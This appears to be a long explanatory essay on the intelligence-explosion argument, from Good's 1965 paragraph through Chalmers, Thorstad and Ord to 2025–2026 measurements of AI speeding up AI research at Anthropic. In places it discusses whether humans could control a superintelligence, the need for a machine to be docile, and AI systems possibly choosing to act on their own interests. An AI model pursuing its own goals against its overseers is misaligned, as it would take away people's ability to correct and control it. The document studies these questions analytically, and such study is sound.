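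Good added subassemblies, which are smaller and more densely connected groups within an assembly. When the assembly breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly becomes active next. A thought can therefore depend on several earlier thoughts as well as the latest one.

Good's example is someone reciting the digits of π. If no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, the last six digits recited always determine the next one, as 415926 determines 5. The last digit alone is not enough, because different digits follow 6, for example, in different places. If the subassemblies for each digit fade at different rates, those still active will indicate which digits came recently and in what order.

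Good used the same mechanism to explain meaning. When a person hears a statement, it leaves certain subassemblies active, and these change what the person is likely to think next. Good argued that these subassemblies physically store the statement's meaning for that person. Storing meanings is also much more efficient than storing sentences. If each proposition could be worded in 100 ways and the brain stored every wording separately, associating two propositions would require 100 × 100 = 10,000 links, instead of a single link between their meanings. Good concluded that questions of meaning mattered to the machine's design, and he expected the machine to be highly skilled with language.

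Good also thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with many parts working at once. Electronic pulses might become a million times faster than those in the brain, but the cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel. He suggested connecting artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers, so that more accurate tuning would mean a stronger connection. He was not certain that all this was necessary, because real neurons are unreliable and the brain must devote some of its activity to redundancy. A machine with reliable parts might need fewer operations.

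In his conclusions, which he described as "primarily the opinions of the writer", Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1959 he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the whole explosion. All these dates have passed. His ideas about design have lasted better, since today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware and handle language with ease, although they don't use the radio transmitters he proposed.

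This work on the brain supports the claim that people could build a first ultraintelligent machine, but it does little to show what would happen next. Good acknowledged this, writing that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### What the definition leaves open

Even if every machine in a sequence designs a better one, there won't necessarily be an explosion. That depends on how large the improvements are, how long each takes, and whether they continue, none of which the definition specifies. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on an imaginary scale of design ability and takes one year to produce its successor. The table shows four possible outcomes for the next ten machines.

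| Size of each improvement | Time for each improvement | Ability after ten improvements | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | Half as long as the one before | 5,767 | 2 years |
| 50% every time | Twice as long as the one before | 5,767 | 1,023 years |
| 50 points, then 25, and so on | Half as long as the one before | 199.9 | 2 years |
| 50 points, then 25, and so on | Twice as long as the one before | 199.9 | 1,023 years |

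Every machine in the table is better than its predecessor, so step 3 holds throughout, but only the first row looks like an intelligence explosion. In the second row, the machines become just as able as those in the first, but this takes more than 950 years. In the third, ability roughly doubles within two years and then levels off just below 200, however many more machines follow.

In 1959 Good had described a critical size, which was a reason to expect a fast transition, and in 1962 a ceiling, which was a way for improvement to stop. He mentions neither in the 1965 paragraph, although he cites the 1951, 1959 and 1962 texts there. The word "unquestionably" is therefore stronger than the paragraph supports.

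The 1965 paper contains a reason why each round might be slow. Good warned that, without advances in theory, designing the first machine might take a prohibitive number of experiments, and he expected tests of his own brain theory to be "laborious and expensive". An ultraintelligent designer would presumably need fewer trials than people, but it would still have to build and test some of its ideas, so each round would include time for that work as well as for thinking.

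Part of step 4 is also redundant. Good says that the explosion would leave human intelligence far behind, but an ultraintelligent machine is already far ahead of it by definition. The explosion adds a further gap between the first machine and its successors. The argument does support the more limited conclusion that once machines are much better than people at designing machines, forecasters can no longer assume that progress will keep the pace set by human researchers. The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument with explicit premises to cover some of the missing steps.

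### The condition of docility

The "last invention" claim assumes that the ultraintelligent machine would take over the work of inventing. It also depends on the machine telling people how to control it, since Good did not assume they would already know. But people could rely on its advice only if it was already honest and cooperative, which is a large part of what they would be trying to ensure.

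James Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paragraph often leave out the condition that the machine be docile. Good also left it out when he repeated in his conclusions that the machine would be the last invention people need make.

Vinge wrote that Good "captured the essence of the runaway" but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

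Good discussed the dangers only briefly. In 1959 he named extermination as a possible outcome, and in 1965 he wrote that the human race might become redundant. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do harm on the same scale.

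The main disagreement is about whether a less intelligent party can control a more intelligent one. Vinge's comparison with animals is weak evidence on this question, because engineers can at least try to choose their machines' goals, whereas rabbits had no influence over what humans want. Vinge also wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions".

Good became more pessimistic in old age. He opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 biographical note, quoted by Barrat, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He believed that international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings.

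### Where the loop begins

Good's 1965 argument begins with a machine that already far surpasses every human at everything. Most other versions, including Good's earlier ones, begin with a less capable machine. In 1959 the machine only had to be "good enough", and in 1962 it was the educated equivalent of Newton or somewhat better.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, set a more specific threshold in 1966, in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. Minsky saw no inherent reason why a machine could not have both, but the programs of the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement,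 he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He thought the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change human activities and aspirations, whether or not people could keep some control of the machines.

Minsky's conditions make the loop easier to examine, because a researcher could test for them and a program could meet them without being better than people at poetry or politics. In 1959 Good had seen the importance of recognising improvements. He asked how a machine could tell that it had found a better way to classify its experiences, and answered that it would need some measure of simplicity, even a poor one. He did not need to ask this in 1965, because a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity must also be better at judging designs.

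Later writers moved the starting point down to human level or left it open. Vinge had little doubt that if people could create a machine equivalent to a human, they could construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues credit Good with the idea that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. That idea fits the 1959 report better than the 1965 definition, since a machine might be able to improve itself while still being worse than people at many things.

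| Version | Machine that starts the process |
|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | "Good enough" to design a better machine |
| Good, 1962 | Equivalent to an educated Newton, or better |
| Good, 1965 | Far beyond every human in every intellectual activity |
| Minsky, 1966 | Understands its own workings and recognises improvements |
| Vinge, 1993 | Equivalent to a human |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues | Smart enough to make itself smarter |

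A machine that only matches a human designer is easier to build than one that far surpasses every human, but it makes the next step of the argument harder to justify. If 1,000 engineers build a machine exactly as good at design as one of them, they have gained one more colleague. To speed up the work much, the machine would have to be faster or cheaper than a person, or people would have to run many copies of it. In 1962 Good described similar advantages. He expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons, and he thought machines could link up and act as one, while human committees were limited to slow speech. He left both points out of the 1965 paragraph because a machine that already far surpassed every human designer would not need these advantages.

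## Whether the intelligence-explosion argument goes through

Good's 1965 paragraph does not show that a machine able to design a better machine would lead to a long run of large, quick improvements. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing steps by writing out every premise, so that a critic would have to say which one fails.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows:

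1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again with that proviso.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long if no defeater intervenes.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he defends a much slower process than Vinge's hard takeoff. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

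Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. He also thinks the brain is a machine that engineers could eventually simulate. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machine would be conscious.

The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI by a method that Chalmers calls extendible, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve it to produce geniuses reliably. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original, although fast emulations might help to find another method. Machine learning, which produced today's leading AI systems, looks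 extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the upper limit of intelligence with humans, but a critic could argue that it has, or that humans are at a peak with no gradual path leading higher.

The third premise is Good's loop. Each machine builds a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed ratio, and enough of these steps lead to AI++. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that any gain in intelligence brings an equal proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations produce a hundredfold gain. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

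For Chalmers's argument, it is enough that the thesis holds for one type of system over a limited number of generations, such as 100. The argument also doesn't depend on there being a single quantity called intelligence. Programming ability could take its place, provided that better programmers can create still better ones and that other important abilities improve along with programming. But machines might keep getting better at programming without getting better at science or diplomacy, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle.

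Some defeaters are disasters, such as a nuclear war, or shortages of energy and money. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely, meaning a lack of interest in building better machines or deliberate efforts to prevent it. AI+ systems might decide that building successors is against their interests, although Good had already answered that a selfish machine could upgrade itself. Governments might also ban the research. When Chalmers discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not impose a ban, because that would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first. A successful ban would stop the explosion without refuting the argument, which concludes only that an explosion will happen if no defeater intervenes.

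### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and that intelligence is measurable. He disputes the claim that machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and most of his objections apply to Chalmers's third premise.

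Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. He suggests that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next generation more than 10% more intelligent. His example is Alan Turing, whose relatively small advantage over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the pattern lasts through many rounds. He also objects that the example treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, when some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are right, so the proportionality thesis remains a conjecture.

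Thorstad also offers evidence against it, which is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s the US Food and Drug Administration approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, but in the 2000s it approved fewer than one. The research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from the people working on it.

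An intelligence explosion could happen even if research becomes much less productive, as long as the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Moore's law shows that this is possible in principle. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for 43 years, or about 21 times, while annual research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. If cumulative effort grew about as fast as annual effort, each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of output. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips they designed, their numbers would have grown faster than the difficulty of their work. However, the chip industry also needed ever more expensive factories, and AI software may behave quite differently.

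Bottlenecks are a separate problem, because one slow step can hold up an entire process. In an example Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, a program runs at most ten times faster if a tenth of its work can't be sped up, however fast the rest runs. The same limit applies to research if people still have to do a tenth of the work at the old pace. One reply is that the slow part may shrink. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. Another reply is that research running ten times faster would already be an enormous change.

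Nobody disputes that physical limits exist. They rule out infinite growth but leave open how far a finite explosion would go. Thorstad notes that the transistors on the best chips are only about ten atoms across, that packing them more densely risks overheating, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out endless growth but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. Growth might still stop well before machines reach the limits of physics. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that even the best possible silicon chip or neural network may be far worse than some other design, and that training data may lack what a system needs to learn certain skills.

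Thorstad's remaining objection is about measurement. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The chess example depends heavily on the scale, however. Ord explains that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Whether progress in chess counts as linear or exponential therefore depends on which scale one prefers, and "proportionate" has no definite meaning until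 somebody chooses a measure. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it doesn't rescue Chalmers's argument, which Chalmers concedes fails on some scales.

### Returns to research

Recent work often measures the efficiency of AI software rather than its intelligence. Efficiency here means how much work a system can do with a given amount of computing power. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson summarise the feedback loop in a number called the returns to research, or r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. For example, if doubling all the research effort so far makes software four times as efficient, r is 2.

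The threshold is 1 because, once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The cumulative effort needed for each further doubling also grows, by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Growth in effort needed per doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
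|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

When r is 0.5, software keeps improving, but the percentage growth rate falls. When r is 1, the workforce grows exactly as fast as the difficulty, and growth is exponential. When r is 2, the doublings come faster and faster until the formula reaches infinity after about 41 months. This is the growth equation X′ = gX^φ again, with φ = 2 − 1/r, so φ is above 1 whenever r is. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent φ, which has the same threshold.)

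Duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas both reduce r. If twice as many researchers work at the same time, some of them will make the same discoveries or get in one another's way, so they won't produce twice as much. Thorstad's argument that ideas become harder to find amounts to a prediction that r will eventually fall below 1 and stay there. Estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models have margins of error wide enough to include values above and below 1.

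In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made a more generous assumption. A constant amount of design effort would double a machine's capacity every 18 months, however advanced the machine already was, and the effort available would grow in proportion to its capacity, which gives φ = 2. Bostrom cited Moore's law in support, but Thorstad objects that the research effort behind it rose eighteenfold rather than staying constant. The correction is fair, but with r at roughly 5 for Moore's law, it only lowers φ to 1.8, which is still well above 1. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends mostly on the claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

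### Computing power and training time

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. Suppose a lab owns 10,000 chips and a serious test of a new training method occupies 1,000 of them for a month. The lab can run ten such tests a month, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. Extra researchers could still help by choosing better tests, catching errors earlier, or learning more from small experiments.

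The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, more cognitive labour can largely make up for fewer chips, and if it is zero, extra labour is useless without extra chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this elasticity for frontier AI research and gets opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, labour is a good substitute for computing power, so an explosion could proceed without many more chips. The other model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and its estimate is about zero. The data on research computing and wages are limited, but the precise estimates matter less than whether useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, which nobody knows.

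A shortage of computing power can push r below the threshold. Suppose r would be 1.5 if researchers had all the chips they wanted. If the shortage means that doubling the number of AI researchers brings only half a doubling of effective research effort, r falls to 0.75, and software progress slows instead of accelerating.

Software is only one feedback loop that could drive an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds two more, in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. If better software is not enough to sustain an explosion, better chips might be, and if those are not enough, AI could also help produce more of them. An explosion that relied on these loops would be slower, because a lab can train a new model much faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

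Training time imposes another delay. When r is 2 in the table, the tenth doubling takes about 16 days. If developers have to train a new model to benefit from a discovery, and training takes three months, improvements can't follow one another that quickly. Better methods could shorten the training run, but a lab might prefer to use them to train a more capable model in the same three months. Eth and Davidson considered systems that repeatedly speed up their own training, but they did not suggest that this could continue indefinitely. The value of r does not account for this delay because it compares research effort with output, regardless of how long each round takes.

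### Why generation time matters

Ord's analysis centres on this delay. Real feedback happens in steps, whereas the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the sound grows in steps of that length. The time for one turn of an AI feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time, may be months or years.

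In the growth equation, X can reach infinity in a finite time if growth is continuous, but not if it comes in yearly steps. With φ = 2, g = 1 a year and X = 1 at the start, continuous growth takes X to infinity after one year. If the same gain arrives only at the end of each year, X² is added to X once a year, and the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but X is finite in every year, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

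Growth to a vertical asymptote therefore requires infinitely many generations within a finite time. Ord proves that such growth has exactly two conditions: the generation times must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and capability must pass every finite level as the generations continue.

Suppose that each generation doubles capability and the first one takes 12 months. The table compares three schedules for the generations that follow.

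| Generations completed | Capability | Months elapsed if every generation takes 12 months | Months elapsed if each takes half as long as the last | Months elapsed if generation k takes 12/k months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 21 | 22 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 22.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 23.98 | 35.1 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 360 | just under 24 | 47.9 |

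If each generation doubles capability and takes 12 months, capability grows exponentially, doubling every year. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last, starting from 12 months, infinitely many generations fit within two years, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months.

If generation k takes 12/k months, the generations last 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for a singularity, because their total, 12 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), grows without limit. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 together come to more than 1/2, and so do the next four terms, the next eight and so on. Capability overtakes every exponential curve but never becomes infinite.

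The two schedules with shrinking times are identical for the first two generations and only a month apart after the third. Anyone trying to tell them apart then would need very accurate measurements and would still have to assume that the pattern continues. If the times keep halving, the tenth generation must take about 17 hours, the twentieth about a minute, and the thirtieth about six hundredths of a second. On the 12/k schedule, the thirtieth still takes about 12 days.

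The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff used a similar halving schedule in a 1985 argument. Suppose that human-level AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and speed becomes infinite within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it could happen without any increase in intelligence.

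The size of each improvement matters much less than one might expect. If generation times keep halving, capability becomes infinite within 24 months even if each generation adds only one point. If generation k instead takes 12/k months, capability remains finite at every date, however large the finite gain per generation.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better method for the main stage of training takes months. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same.

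If generation time has a lower limit, an intelligence explosion could begin at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI takes over more of the work. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth would continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate, then level off as capability approaches a ceiling. Suppose that each generation doubles capability, the first three take 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. Capability would remain finite but grow 65,536-fold in five years, over 16 generations. If every generation took 12 months, it would grow only 32-fold in the same period.

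Ord also warns against reading too much into short records. Growth in a capability of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that fits a curve with no asymptote, even though it looks like the approach to a singularity. The same caution applies to evidence against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad was right that Turing's success could not establish what happens over many generations, but neither can a few years of falling research productivity.

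Even a measure that reaches infinity may not show much. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when its success rate on a set of tasks reaches 100%, but this shows only that the system no longer makes mistakes on those tasks. Models based on software efficiency have a related weakness, because they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers might perform poorly where nobody can reliably judge their answers. This is a version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, which no value of r can remove.

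### Which version survives

A literal singularity is the hardest version to defend. It requires capability to grow without limit and generation times to shrink to zero quickly enough, and there are good physical and practical reasons to expect neither. The main defenders of the argument depend little on this version. In his reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers defined a singularity simply as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence.

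A finite explosion that reaches superintelligence is still possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely. With gains of 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase would require proportionality to hold for 49 generations. Thorstad's objections are strongest here, because even mildly diminishing returns can greatly reduce the total gain over so many generations. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a coherent path to a software-driven explosion. The path is consistent with existing evidence, but that is weaker support than evidence that it will work. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord thought self-improvement probably would not cause an intelligence explosion.

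A large but bounded acceleration needs much weaker premises. AI has to do most of the research, either faster than people or in much greater numbers, and enough improvements must remain undiscovered to last for some years. Returns to research (r) can be below 1. If r is 0.5 and AI suddenly raises a lab's research effort tenfold, software will at first improve ten times as fast, although the pace will then decline. Generation times don't have to approach zero, and some tasks can remain slow. Thorstad's bottleneck example allows a tenfold speed-up when a tenth of the work can't go any faster. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced AI progress every year, which he considers potentially dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve never changes.

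Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the bounded version from AI research to technology in general, and argues that a century of progress in a decade looks likely even under conservative assumptions. This extension needs further evidence, because medicine, energy and manufacturing depend on physical experiments and construction that may be harder to speed up than software. The claim is also about the pace of progress, not how intelligent the machines will become. A tenfold acceleration in AI research could lead to superintelligence within a few years, or it could use up the available improvements and stop at machines only somewhat better than the best human researchers.

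## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows about AI improving AI

The measurements of 2025 and 2026 bear on three claims: that AI does much of the work of AI research, that it speeds up progress, and that the speed-up feeds on itself, as in an intelligence explosion. Each claim could be true without the next. The evidence supports the first well and the second moderately, but leaves the third open. Most of the detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which sells the systems in question and decides how much of its internal data outsiders may publish.

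### How much of the work AI does

The most widely quoted figures appear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which more than 20 people published in September 2026, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They cite Anthropic's statement that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose even more, from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

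The share of code is larger because writing code to an engineer's instructions is a smaller job than completing a piece of work with little supervision. Level 5, a higher level of automation on Anthropic's scale, was still at 0% when the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan commented on it. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would then do the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise, and would remain the bottleneck. He cites ordinary software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code and release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much their users have gained.

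A rising share can also mislead because AI makes it easy to do tasks that people would otherwise have skipped. If a team still does 74 tasks itself and hands AI 26 more that it would once have skipped, AI does 26% of the tasks but the team has saved no time. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, has seen colleagues generate this kind of extra work, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Anthropic's figures do not show how much of the 26% is work of this kind.

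METR's own tests avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates each model's time horizon, the task length beyond which the model fails more often than it succeeds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails at half the tasks of that length, so somebody has to catch the failures. Growth with a constant doubling time is also exponential, not hyperbolic.

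Models did worse when METR tested their judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that developers can use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, wherever a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Finding out whether a new research direction works may take months, so models get much less feedback to learn from. AI now carries out a large part of AI research, but there is little sign that it can decide what research to do.

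### From more code to faster research

The first controlled evidence on speed came from a trial METR ran in early 2025, which randomly assigned the tasks for which open-source developers could use AI. AI made the tasks take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) has since estimated that, with newer AI, developers from the original group took 18% less time and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI never entered the experiment.

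Surveys give larger numbers, but the trial is a good reason to distrust them. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

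The amount of code merged is a more objective figure. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa estimated how large the true gain might be. In the simplest model, where research output depends on both coding and other work, an M-fold rise in code multiplies output by M^β, where β is the share of a researcher's time that coding used to take. Kwa sets β at 0.5, so eight times as much code gives about 2.83 times as much research. Kwa is unsure of β, though, and the same formula gives 1.9 times as much research if β is 0.3 and 4.3 times as much if it is 0.7.

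The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily coding can replace other research work. If coding is a poor replacement, researchers will shift their time to other work once coding becomes easy. An eightfold rise in code then means that AI has made each hour of coding far more than eight times as productive, which frees a lot of time. If coding is a good replacement, researchers will spend most of their day on it, and a smaller gain per hour can explain the same rise. The quality of the extra code affects the estimate more.

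| Assumption about the new code | Research output per person, compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| As valuable as the old code, line for line | 2.83 times |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.33 to 2.66 times |
| The same, and AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same result | 1.84 to 2.08 times |

Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, assuming that AI helps only with code. He notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling.

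Even if this is right, research as a whole would speed up by less, because it also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stays the same, a 2.83-fold gain in labour makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold gain in labour. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall progress, even though its engineers were producing so much more code.

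### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the second claim. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic invited the researchers while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

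METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the index's growth from March 2024 to October 2025 with its growth since then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
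|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have brought the pace to about 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

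Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also said that some of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can examine the benchmark scores, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration.

Others have questioned the shape of the benchmark curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results from public models alone could reflect a one-off jump that came with Anthropic's larger Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph and shows that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits quite well. This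 would still be an acceleration, but part of the measured gain would have come from a single larger model.

"Twice as fast" is also hard to define for a benchmark index. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so any comparison of speeds depends on the scale, as it did with chess ratings. The kind of task matters too. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, but had too little data to be sure. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks".

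Anthropic's statements point in the same direction as METR's estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

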